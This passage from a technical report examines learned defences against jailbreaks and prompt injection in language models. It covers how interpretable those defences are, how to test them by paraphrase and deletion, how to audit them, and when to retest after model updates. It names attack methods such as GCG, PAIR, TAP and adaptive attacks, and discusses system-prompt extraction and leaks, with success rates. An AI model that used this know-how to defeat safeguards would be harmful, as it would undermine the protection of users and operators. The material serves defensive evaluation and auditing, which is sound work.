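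The Mistral sentence is more explicit, which Xiong and colleagues attribute to Mistral's weaker safety training. The search settings could also explain the difference. The search for Mistral gave refusals ten times the weight of ordinary answers and scored candidates by how likely they made refusals that Llama-2 had written. If many of those refusals opened with an apology, a sentence that dictates an apology would score well even if Mistral went on to comply.

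The Mistral sentence also prescribes the phrase "I'm sorry", which keyword scoring counts as a refusal, so the test may have missed harmful answers that opened with an apology. This is an inference from the wording, and Xiong and colleagues don't report any such replies. A team could check by replacing "I'm sorry" with a phrase that isn't on the keyword list, such as "Good afternoon", and having a judge model score the replies with each version. If harmful answers were equally rare with both, the protection would not depend on the apology. If they were rare only with the original, the apology would be helping Mistral to refuse. If they were common even with the original, the keyword results would be too favourable.

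A reviewer can spot this possible flaw only because the component is in English. An unreadable token string could exploit the scoring rule in the same way, and the reviewer would have no reason to suspect it.

### Perplexity as a measure of interpretability

Xiong and colleagues use perplexity to compare how interpretable different defences are. For a text of *n* tokens, it is

perplexity = 2^(−(1/n) × [log₂ p(x₁) + log₂ p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log₂ p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)])

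If a language model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their base-2 logarithms are −1, −2 and −3. These average −2, so the perplexity is 2² = 4, which represents the same average uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely tokens. If the third token were a rare name with a probability of 1/1,024, its logarithm would be −10, the average would be −4.33 and the perplexity would be about 20. A single unexpected word can raise the perplexity of a short text fivefold.

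Xiong and colleagues report these scores for the defences they used on Llama-2:

| Defence | Perplexity |
| --- | --- |
| Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO) token string | 8,781 |
| Self-Reminder | 298 |
| Learned sentence | 57 |
| Goal Prioritization | 41 |
| Default system prompt | 26 |

Perplexity clearly separates the token string from the English prompts, but it is a poor guide to how well an English prompt shows its purpose. Self-Reminder tells the model not to "generate harmful or misleading content", yet its perplexity is five times that of the sentence asking for a thorough response, whose wording doesn't reveal its purpose.

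The reminder may score badly because it calls the model "a responsible Llama-2", an unusual phrase. In a 20-token sentence, making one token about a million times less likely doubles the perplexity. The default system prompt may score well because its length gives the scoring model more context for each word, and because it is widely published, so the scoring model may have seen it in training. These factors have little to do with whether a person can understand the prompt.

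The scores, and perhaps their order, also depend on which model calculates them. Xiong and colleagues used GPT-4 but don't explain how they obtained its probabilities for text it had not written, which OpenAI's API does not normally return.

Perplexity is therefore useful for flagging unreadable components. A low score shows only that the wording is predictable, and the sentence about the museum would probably score low too.

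The title of the Defensive Prompt Patch paper also changed, from "A Robust and Interpretable Defense" in the 2024 preprint to "A Robust and Generalizable Defense" in Xiong and colleagues' 2025 conference version. The 2024 abstract uses "interpretable" twice, while the 2025 abstract omits the word and doesn't explain the change.

### Meaning in token strings

A token string that looks like gibberish can still have a meaning for the model. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, tested this by searching for strings that imitate ordinary prompts. They had Vicuna-7B write 100 replies to each of 100 prompts from the Alpaca dataset. For each prompt, they used the search procedure of Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) to find a token string that made those replies as likely as possible.

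For comparison, they showed GPT-4 the same replies and asked it to guess the prompt. To measure how closely a substitute *s* matches the original prompt *o*, they averaged this difference over replies *d* that the model wrote to the original:

log p(d | o) − log p(d | s)

This average estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if each reply is equally likely under both prompts. One of the original prompts was "Name two ways to aerate soil." GPT-4's reconstruction, "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", had a divergence of 19.4, while the string found by the search, "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", had a divergence of 3.7. If the logarithms are natural, a typical reply is about 40 times less likely with the string than with the original prompt, and about 270 million times less likely with GPT-4's question. These ratios are large because small differences in the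 probability of each token multiply over the length of a reply.

The string therefore imitates the original much better than a fluent English question on the same subject does. It is also partly readable. "Aerate soil" appears intact, and "két" is Hungarian for "two", a detail that GPT-4's question leaves out.

Some of the readable words probably come from the starting point. For 92 of the 100 prompts, searching from GPT-4's guess produced a string closer to the original than the guess itself, compared with only about 54 when the search started from arbitrary tokens. Much of the advantage depended on starting with a sensible English prompt.

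The strings also worked on other models. Melamed and colleagues gave the 100 strings to several models and had GPT-4 judge whether each reply answered the original prompt. Replies got the top mark 71% of the time on Vicuna-7B, the model used to find the strings, 75% on Gemini Pro, 62% on GPT-4 and 36% on Claude 3 Haiku. At least part of what the strings convey is therefore not specific to one model. In a separate test on the Pythia family of models, strings found on small models worked less well on larger ones. A defence string learned on a small open model may likewise work less well on a large commercial one.

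Even tokens that look meaningless seem to affect the model's behaviour, so a reviewer can't understand a string by picking out the words they recognise. Melamed and colleagues replaced each of the first six tokens in turn with a placeholder for an unknown word. The replacements generally changed the model's behaviour more in the strings than in the original prompts.

How much word order mattered in the learned strings depended on the model. On the Pythia models, shuffling the tokens nearly always damaged the original prompt more than the learned string. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, it damaged the learned string more in about three-quarters of cases. The strings therefore have no common grammar that a reviewer could learn.

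Melamed and colleagues also tried to make the strings more readable. When they limited the vocabulary to tokens that appear in English text, removing about 15,000 of the 32,000, the strings had fewer strange characters and imitated the originals about as well. When they penalised unnatural wording, the resulting string was closer to the original than the unpenalised one in only 30% of comparisons. A team training a defence string could therefore try restricting the vocabulary first. The penalty formula printed in the paper rewards improbable wording, so its sign needs to be reversed before use.

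Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, found that optimized prompts consist mostly of punctuation and noun tokens that are relatively rare in the training data. A small subset of the model's activations was enough to tell these prompts from natural language. An earlier study, summarised in *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024), compared machine-made prompts with similar natural ones and found that the two often follow different paths through a model's layers. A machine-made prompt can therefore produce the same replies as an English sentence without the model processing it the same way.

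These experiments began with a prompt whose meaning was known. The RPO suffix did not come from such a prompt, because the search only made refusals more likely. A team could still look for an English equivalent by collecting the model's replies with the suffix in place, asking a language model to write a prompt that would produce them, and measuring the divergence between the two prompts. This measurement is necessary because a plausible English version can behave very differently from the suffix, as GPT-4's question about soil shows.

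### Looking up the nearest word

Learned vectors contain no tokens, so the obvious way to read them is to find the token whose embedding is closest to each vector. This works badly when the vectors lie far from every token's embedding.

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, with "cat" at (1, 0) and "law" at (0, 1). A learned vector at (100, 90) is 133.8 units from "cat" and 133.9 from "law". The lookup returns "cat", even though the vector is almost as close to "law". Comparing directions instead of distances would favour "cat" more clearly, but would ignore the vector's size, which may affect what the model does.

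DefensiveTokens pose this problem in practice because they are much larger than word embeddings, with an average total of 4,332 against 34. The largest token in the vocabulary has a total of only 47. Chen and colleagues took this gap as a hint that ordinary tokens could almost never provide a similar defence.

However, the size of the vectors is a poor measure of what training put into them, because their random starting values already had totals of about 3,270, roughly three-quarters of the final figure. Training also produced a working defence when the vectors started from the embedding of a space. Five such vectors reduced attack success on AlpacaFarm from 69.2% to 2.4%, although the win rate fell by two points. Comparing the trained vectors with their own starting values would be more informative than comparing them with words.

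Nearest-word lookup can also mislead when the vectors are close to words. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) puts forward the hypothesis that, for any text of a given length, there is a set of vectors that meets two conditions:

1. It performs a task almost as well as the best possible vectors.
2. The nearest-word lookup turns it into that text.

In the two-number example, every vector whose first number is larger than its second is closer to "cat" than to "law". Training could find a useful vector anywhere in that large region, and the lookup would still return "cat". With thousands of numbers per vector, training has far more room. According to *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2024), the same research showed that vectors that perform a task well can correspond to arbitrary text, or even to text that contradicts the task.

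One example from a real defence is Directed Representation Optimization (DRO), which starts from a written prompt and trains its vectors. The words nearest to the trained vectors are almost always those of the original prompt, so a reviewer who relied on looking up the nearest words would conclude that nothing had changed. Yet in Zheng and colleagues' tests, the trained vectors protected much better than the original prompt.

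### Making a model describe its vectors

Ramati and colleagues had the model put its own vectors into words. Their method, InSPEcT, works in four steps:

1. The model processes the learned vectors, and the software saves the hidden states they produce at a chosen layer.
2. The model starts a second run on a text that contains descriptions of several other tasks and ends with a row of placeholder tokens, one for each vector.
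3. At a chosen layer of the second run, the software replaces the placeholders' hidden states with the saved ones.
4. The model continues the text. If it treats the saved states as a task, it should describe that task in the style of the examples.

This method doesn't assume that each vector stands for one word, because the model interprets all the vectors together. Ramati and colleagues tested it on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with vectors trained to classify text, for example by topic or sentiment. For each task, they trained 12 sets of 7 to 56 vectors each.

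The best descriptions named all the categories and closely matched human-written ones. One set of vectors for sorting reviews produced "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". Descriptions were generally more accurate for longer sets and for sets that performed their task better. Ramati and colleagues left one of their five tasks out of the main results because its vectors performed poorly and the descriptions were poor too. A reviewer therefore can't tell from a nonsensical description alone whether the vectors are bad or the method has failed.

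Ramati and colleagues also looked for something the developer had not intended the vectors to learn. They used the SNLI dataset, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Certain words appear unusually often with certain answers, which creates known shortcuts. The researchers trained ten sets of vectors on SNLI and asked the model, through the same procedure, which features the vectors used. As training went on, words linked to the shortcuts appeared more often in the descriptions, while common words and randomly chosen ones appeared slightly less often.

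They then checked whether the descriptions matched the model's behaviour. If 65% of the examples that contain "outside" have the answer "follows", but the model gives that answer for 70% of them, its bias for that word is five percentage points. The model was usually biased towards the linked answer when a description mentioned a shortcut word, but the bias averaged about zero when it didn't.

This is the most useful result for someone inspecting a defence, because the descriptions revealed a fault that nobody had written into the task. The statistical test gave a very small p-value, about 3 in 100 billion. But many of the data points came from different stages of the same ten training runs, so they are not independent and the evidence is weaker than it appears. Ramati and colleagues also point out that they did not alter a description and test whether the behaviour changed with it.

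Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, found InSPEcT hard to use because the results depend heavily on the chosen pair of layers. A model with 32 layers has 1,024 possible pairs, most of which produced nonsense. Finding the best pair took about 25 minutes per task on a data-centre processor.

The search also compares the output with the correct description, which is known in an experiment but not in an inspection. A reviewer who tries 1,024 pairs and keeps the description that best matches the developer's claims may find a match by luck. Even if only 1% of the descriptions mentioned safety by chance, that would be about ten descriptions.

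Kongsomjit and colleagues instead trained a translator, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that reads a set of 20 vectors and writes a description. To get training examples, they trained a set of vectors on each of thousands of small tasks and paired each set with a description of its task. In one collection, each of the 5,500 tasks was to sort sentences under five related labels. The other collection had 635 tasks of more varied kinds, such as writing questions or judging whether an explanation makes sense.

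The table shows results on tasks that the translators had not seen. Each score runs from 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Measure | Translator | InSPEcT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting under five labels | Share of correct labels named | 0.80 | 0 |
| Varied tasks | Word overlap with the task description | 0.238 | 0.143 |
| Varied tasks | Similarity in meaning | 0.427 | 0.269 |

For vectors that sorted sentences by musical instrument, the translator named all five instruments but added a harp, a cello and a banjo, while InSPEcT produced an instruction to decide whether Shakespeare or Marlowe wrote a text. Both outputs are fluent and specific, so someone who didn't know the task might have believed either.

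When Kongsomjit and colleagues also used the descriptions as prompts in place of the vectors, they kept 32% of the vectors' performance on average. The descriptions therefore contain information about the tasks, but leave out most of what makes the vectors work.

Both teams studied vectors trained for ordinary tasks. A defence would be harder to describe because it has to change how the model responds to many different requests, and its effect may only appear when an attack is present. The translator also learned from descriptions of what each set of vectors was *meant* to do, which Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge is an approximation. A similar translator trained on defences might describe DefensiveTokens as an instruction to ignore commands in data, which would be true but would leave out Penman's finding that they also make the model skip a second request from the user.

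Another option is to train vectors that are easier to interpret from the start. Kongsomjit and colleagues report that Patel and colleagues (2025) found this often makes the vectors perform worse. A team would have to decide how much protection to give up for a description that might still be incomplete.

### Three tests beyond reading

Three experiments can show more about a component than reading its text: predicting the model's behaviour from the text, replacing it with a paraphrase, and deleting parts of it. The table shows how to interpret the results.

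| Test | Result | What it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predict | Predictions are right | The text conveys what the component does |
| | Predictions are wrong | Reading the text is not enough to review it |
| Paraphrase | Protection stays, and a neutral sentence gives none | The meaning provides the protection |
| | Protection stays, and a neutral sentence also protects | Almost any added text would work |
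| | Protection falls | The exact words or tokens matter |
| Delete | Protection falls | The component needs that part while the rest is in place |
| | Protection stays | That part does nothing, or another part can do its job |

In the prediction test, readers should not know how the component performed. They could read the learned sentence, the hand-written reminder and a neutral sentence, then predict which will make the model refuse most often. They should also make predictions about individual requests, because guessing that a "safety prompt" will increase refusals reveals little.

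The Mistral sentence is well suited to this. Taken literally, it should make the model apologise to a customer with a faulty phone charger, but not to someone who asks for help with a crime. If Mistral apologises only to the second person, the ordinary meaning of "defective components" doesn't explain the phrase's effect on the model. If it apologises to both, the literal meaning has some effect. A shop that sells spare parts would then want to know whether its customers still get useful answers.

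Researchers can test descriptions of vectors in the same way. Ramati and colleagues did this in their SNLI experiment and found that the words in a description helped predict where the model would be biased.

Xiong and colleagues' results already include a rough example of the paraphrase test. Their "stay alert" suffix for Llama-2 is almost a paraphrase of the Self-Reminder prompt. The table compares the success rates of attacks against each.

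| Attack | Self-Reminder | "Stay alert" suffix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base64 | 3% | 0% |
| ICA | 29% | 9% |
| AutoDAN | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 4% | 4% |
| PAIR | 2% | 2% |
| TAP | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive ICA | 41% | 20% |
| Adaptive GCG | 21% | 15% |
| Adaptive AutoDAN | 8% | 17% |
| Adaptive change of sampling settings | 26% | 44% |

In the standard tests, the two prompts performed almost identically except against ICA, where the difference is too large to be chance. This suggests that the shared meaning, or the shared words, provided most of the protection. The averages under adaptive attack are also nearly the same, at 24.1% and 23.9%, but they combine large differences in both directions. Reporting only the averages would wrongly suggest that the wording made no difference against adaptive attackers.

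The comparison isn't well controlled, because the two prompts also differ slightly in what they ask for, and Xiong and colleagues don't state where they placed the reminder in the standard tests. A better test would use a language model to write perhaps 20 paraphrases of the learned sentence, try each in the same position, and report how much the results vary. Defensive Prompt Patch already creates such paraphrases when GPT-4 rewrites the starting sentence, so a team that saves each paraphrase's scores gets a first version of this test without extra experiments.

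The team should judge paraphrases by refusals and by the quality of ordinary answers, not by whether the replies have the same probabilities. GPT-4's question about aerating soil had a large divergence from the original prompt, yet it would probably have got a useful answer.

Someone has to propose a meaning for a token string before anyone can paraphrase it. The equivalent test for a vector is to use its description as a prompt, as Kongsomjit and colleagues did. For a defence, the team would measure how much of the protection the description kept. If it kept most of the protection, the team might prefer to use the description, because customers could send it through any text API.

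For the deletion test, the team removes one word or phrase at a time and repeats the attacks. In the Llama-2 sentence, it could remove "thorough", then "former", then the whole phrase "to the former user's question". If only the last deletion weakened the defence, that would suggest the sentence directs the model back to the underlying request. The second suffix has one part about ignoring harmful instructions and another about answering relevant questions thoroughly. If each part does what it appears to do, deleting the part about answering questions should make ordinary answers worse without affecting refusals.

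Removing single parts can miss those that back each other up. Suppose a sentence contains the phrases "be careful" and "avoid harm", with these invented results:

| Version | Attack success |
| --- | --- |
| Whole sentence | 4% |
| Without "be careful" | 5% |
| Without "avoid harm" | 5% |
| Without both | 40% |

Deleting each phrase on its own suggests that neither matters, but together the two phrases provide nearly all the protection. The team should therefore also delete phrases in pairs, at least those it suspects of doing the same job. It should also repeat each deletion with neutral words in the gap, because removing words changes the text's length as well as its meaning.

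Telling a 4% attack success rate from a 10% one, with a difference of two standard errors, takes about 140 attacks per version of the prompt. Testing a ten-word sentence whole and then with each word removed in turn means 11 versions, which would need nearly 1,600 replies. A team that can read the model's log probabilities could first measure how much each deletion lowers the log probability of a refusal, then run the full set of attacks only on the deletions that lower it most.

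With token strings, deletion is less likely to single out one important part. When Melamed and colleagues replaced tokens in their strings, they found that most had some effect. Knowing that a stray bracket is necessary also doesn't explain what it does. The operator would still learn that a small copying error could weaken the defence.

The team can run the same test on vectors by removing one of the five DefensiveTokens at a time. Chen and colleagues trained single vectors that protected the two Llama models about as well as five, but this doesn't mean that four of the five contribute nothing, because the five were trained together and each may depend on the others. Only removing vectors from the finished set would show how much each one contributes.

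## Auditing a defence and keeping it under review

A developer can run all these tests on its own component, but customers, regulators and independent researchers first have to find out what the component is and which model uses it. An outside audit should establish whether the service uses the component its developer describes, whether the developer made it as stated, and whether it protects as well as reported.

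### The steps of an audit

1. Get the exact component and its position in the input. For text, this means every character, including spaces and line breaks. For vectors, it means the file of numbers at full precision.
2. Record the model version, the system prompt, the sampling settings and the chat template, which is the set of markers that software puts around each message.
3. Get the training data, the target replies and the scoring rule, including the version of any judge model.
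4. Get the search settings and the random seeds. A seed fixes a program's "random" choices so that someone else can repeat them.
5. Rerun the search, or part of it.
6. Repeat the reported tests on the same build, then try new and adaptive attacks.
7. List everything that remained unchecked, with the reason.

A partial rerun can take much less computation than a full one, which for Defensive Prompt Patch needs up to 3.84 million scorings. If the developer saved the last 64 candidates, an auditor could score them all on the 100 training pairs with 6,400 scorings and check whether the chosen sentence ranked first. This would not check how the candidates were produced.

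### A sentence and five vectors

Suppose a shop runs its customer assistant on a closed commercial model and protects it with the "thorough response" sentence, which Xiong and colleagues learned on Llama-2. Another company runs Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own machines with five DefensiveTokens and publishes their vectors. The sentence defends against jailbreaks and the vectors against prompt injection, so the two audits would use different attacks but follow the same steps.

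| What the auditor checks | Sentence on a closed model | Five vectors on an open model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Component | One line of English | 20,480 numbers that nobody can read |
| Model version | A name in the provider's list | Weights that anyone can download |
| Full input, with chat template | The provider may not reveal all of it | The auditor can print it |
| Rerunning the search | Possible on Llama-2, but not exactly | About an hour on four processors |
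| Attacks that need gradients | Impossible | Possible |
| Repeating the tests a year later | The model may have changed | The weights are the same |

The auditor can easily read the sentence but would struggle to reproduce it. Xiong and colleagues list settings such as the number of rounds and the mutation rate, but no random seed, and they identify the model that rewrote the sentences only as GPT-4. Most of their tests used the first 100 AdvBench requests. The training requests came from the same collection, and without a list of them the auditor can't count how many appear in both sets. Even an exact rerun on Llama-2 wouldn't show how well the sentence protects the shop's model, which the auditor can test only through the API.

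The auditor can check the published file of vectors and the training recipe separately. To check the file, the auditor loads the vectors and repeats the AlpacaFarm attack test, which needs no judge model. The result should closely match the published one, because the model, vectors and test are the same.

Retraining gives a less exact check. In Chen and colleagues' five training runs for this model, the attack success rate on SEP averaged about 2.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points. If runs vary roughly along a bell curve, the 95% range for one new run is

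2.77 ± 2.78 × 1.21 × √(1 + 1/5) = 2.77 ± 3.68

so any rate up to about 6.5% would fit the published results. A rate of 20% would not, but the auditor should look for a missing setting before blaming the method. When Chen and colleagues trained five vectors with a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, attack success on AlpacaFarm was 23.6% instead of 0.5%.

The vectors are therefore easier to verify than the sentence, though harder to read. However, the SEP test relies on GPT-4o to judge the replies, and OpenAI could change or withdraw that closed model. Confirming that the vectors work also doesn't explain why they work. If the company offers its model only through an API, outsiders must also check that the service uses the published vectors. They could run their own copy of the model with and without the vectors and see which version's replies are closer to the service's. The shop's auditor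 has no such copy and would need the operator's records.

### How much access auditors need

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need more than black-box (text-only) access. White-box access adds the weights, internal states and gradients, and lets the auditor fine-tune the model. "Outside-the-box" access covers the code, documentation, training data and results of the developer's own tests.

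Auditing a learned defence requires a lot of this outside information. For example, an auditor with access to every weight in the model still couldn't tell how many candidates the developer tried before reporting the best one.

Casper and colleagues also point out that black-box access prevents auditors from studying a system's parts separately. If the shop combines its sentence with an input filter, a low attack success rate could be due to either. A simple remedy would be to let the auditor query the same service with the sentence switched off. Developers who know the test questions can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw, so an auditor should keep some attacks private.

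Cen and Alur (2024) take a more favourable view of black-box access in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. They regard it as the minimum an auditor should have, because it yields direct evidence about the system, protects trade secrets and still works when the developer changes the technology. They would decide on further access case by case, according to what the auditor has to prove. They accept that queries alone can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice, so the disagreement is mostly about how much access to start with.

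Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test. Suppose a developer claims that at most 4% of attacks succeed, but an auditor runs 200 independent attacks and 16 succeed. If the true rate were 4%, 16 or more attacks would succeed in less than 1% of such audits, so the auditor could reject the claim using text-only access.

The starting assumption matters when the evidence is weaker. Suppose 4 of 100 attacks succeed and the required limit is 5%. The developer passes if the auditor has to prove that the defence exceeds the limit, but fails if the developer has to prove that the defence meets it, because the result is also consistent with a true rate of nearly 10%. Cen and Alur compare this choice to legal presumption and the burden of proof. A regulator should set both the starting assumption and the number of attacks before the test.

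Developers can grant deeper access without handing over the model. Casper and colleagues suggest secure rooms at the developer's offices, confidentiality rules like those in financial auditing, and remote interfaces that run an auditor's program on the weights without letting anyone copy them. For a closed model with learned vectors, the provider could run the auditor's gradient attack and return only the model's replies. In January 2024, Casper and colleagues found no widely adopted norms for AI audits, and the voluntary outside audits they knew of had relied mainly on black-box access.

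### Publication and secrecy

If a developer publishes a defence, outsiders can find its mistakes and customers know what shapes the answers they get. But attackers can also study it and practise breaking it on an open model.

Keeping a learned defence prompt secret makes it harder to audit, and many attackers don't need to see it. The attack methods PAIR and TAP usually beat the sentence learned for Mistral in adaptive tests. They need only the model's replies, so keeping the sentence secret would not have stopped them.

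Text prompts are also hard to keep secret. Jawad and Brunel's learned suffix made system prompts harder to extract, but some attempts still succeeded. *System Prompts Leaks* is a public collection of purported system prompts from several commercial models, though some copies may be inaccurate. Learned vectors should be harder to extract because they don't correspond to words the model could output, but an employee could still leak the file containing them.

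A developer can measure how much a defence depends on secrecy by testing it against attackers who have the component and attackers who don't. If attackers succeed 50% of the time with the component and 4% of the time without it, a leak would remove most of the protection. The developer may still prefer to keep the component private for a while, but a safety claim should be based on the 50% rate.

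Confidential disclosure could let a regulator check a defence without making it public. The EU's AI Code of Practice, for example, asks its signatories to include the system prompt in a Model Report, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). A rule that covers only the system prompt might miss a suffix that software adds after the user's message, or a defence made of vectors rather than text.

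### What published system prompts leave out

The system prompts that Anthropic and xAI have published are the nearest precedents for publishing a learned component. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, found in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba disclosed no system prompts for their leading systems.

Anthropic began publishing prompts for its Claude apps in August 2024. By late November 2026, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, it published only one version for each current model. Some chats use that version when web search is off, while others use unpublished versions. None of these prompts apply to the API. The published text also leaves out the descriptions of the tools Claude can use. In April 2026, the software developer Simon Willison got a list of them by asking the model, as he described in *Changes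 in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*.

xAI began publishing the prompts for its Grok chatbot in 2025, after unauthorised changes had caused two public incidents. That July, xAI blamed another failure on a line in the system prompt. Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line did not appear anywhere in the published history. He recommended that the public copy update automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt. xAI's list of repositories in September 2026 still included the prompts, but the last update was on 18 November 2025. Either nothing in those prompts had changed for almost ten months or the public copy was out of date, and an outsider couldn't tell which.

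A published component needs a date, a model version and a statement of which requests include it. An auditor should also compare it with the operator's deployment records, since publication alone doesn't prove that the service uses it.

### Why other changes can weaken a defence

A search fits a component to its surroundings. The probability of a reply *y* is

p_θ(y | T(s, u, d))

where θ stands for the model's weights, T for the chat template, *s* for the system prompt, *u* for the user's text and *d* for the component. The search chooses *d* with θ, T and *s* fixed. If any of them changes, the old test results no longer describe the system in use, and a different component might work better.

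Hosted models sometimes change while keeping the same name. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints (models at particular providers' addresses) for more than four months. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the log probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. These vary even when nothing has changed, so the method averages them over many requests and takes the mean absolute difference between the averages from two periods. An unusually large difference suggests a change. For example, if one token's average moves from −1.20 to −1.50 and another's from −2.00 to −1.90, the difference is (0.30 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.20.

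Six of the ten providers had between 0.8 (Chutes) and 2.2 (Fireworks) likely changes per endpoint per year. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. However, only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

A later method needs only the written output. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts where two first tokens are almost equally likely. At very low temperature, even a slight change to the model can make it output the same one every time. The method doesn't work for models whose temperature customers can't set, which include some of OpenAI's reasoning models.

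Both methods can detect that something has changed, but not whether a defence has become weaker. There seem to be no direct measurements of a learned defence before and after a provider's update, and the closest evidence comes from changing one part of an undefended system. *PsychoSafe* (2026) added a system prompt about how to refuse, without changing the weights, and compliance with harmful requests framed as logical appeals fell from 59.3% to 46.2%. A team that edits its system prompt could therefore shift the attack success rate by more than a learned component does.

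Chat templates are harder to study. In the tests in *ASCII Attack* (2026), the server software added a template that the researchers couldn't see, so they estimated its size from token counts. When they bypassed the template, the result changed by 52.5 percentage points under refusal-phrase matching, three to six times as much as under any judge. They warn that models without a template can produce degenerate text, so these figures don't measure the template's effect on safety. An auditor who used refusal-phrase matching could mistake such a change for a large gain or loss in protection.

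Templates also affect where the learned vectors go. Chen and colleagues put theirs before the marker that begins the input. If an update to the server software moved them after it, the model would receive an arrangement that training never covered.

Some changes are accidental. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak and went unnoticed for weeks. Providers also announce changes often. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, with a revised system prompt, ten weeks after Opus 4.6, so a team that always moves to the newest model might have to retest several times a year.

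### When to retest

A team should retest a learned defence when:

- the provider or operator changes the model, or compresses its weights
- the server software or chat template changes
- someone edits the system prompt, adds a tool or changes the order of messages
- the reasoning or sampling settings change
- monitoring detects an unexplained change in the model's output or refusal rate
- a new type of attack appears, or an attack succeeds in service
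- a set period, such as three months, has passed since the last test.

After a small edit, the team can start with its saved attacks and a fixed set of ordinary requests, and run the full tests if either result changes. A new model needs a new adaptive search straight away, because old attack strings may fail on it with or without the defence. If the judge model changes, the team should rescore some saved replies to avoid mistaking a stricter judge for a weaker defence.
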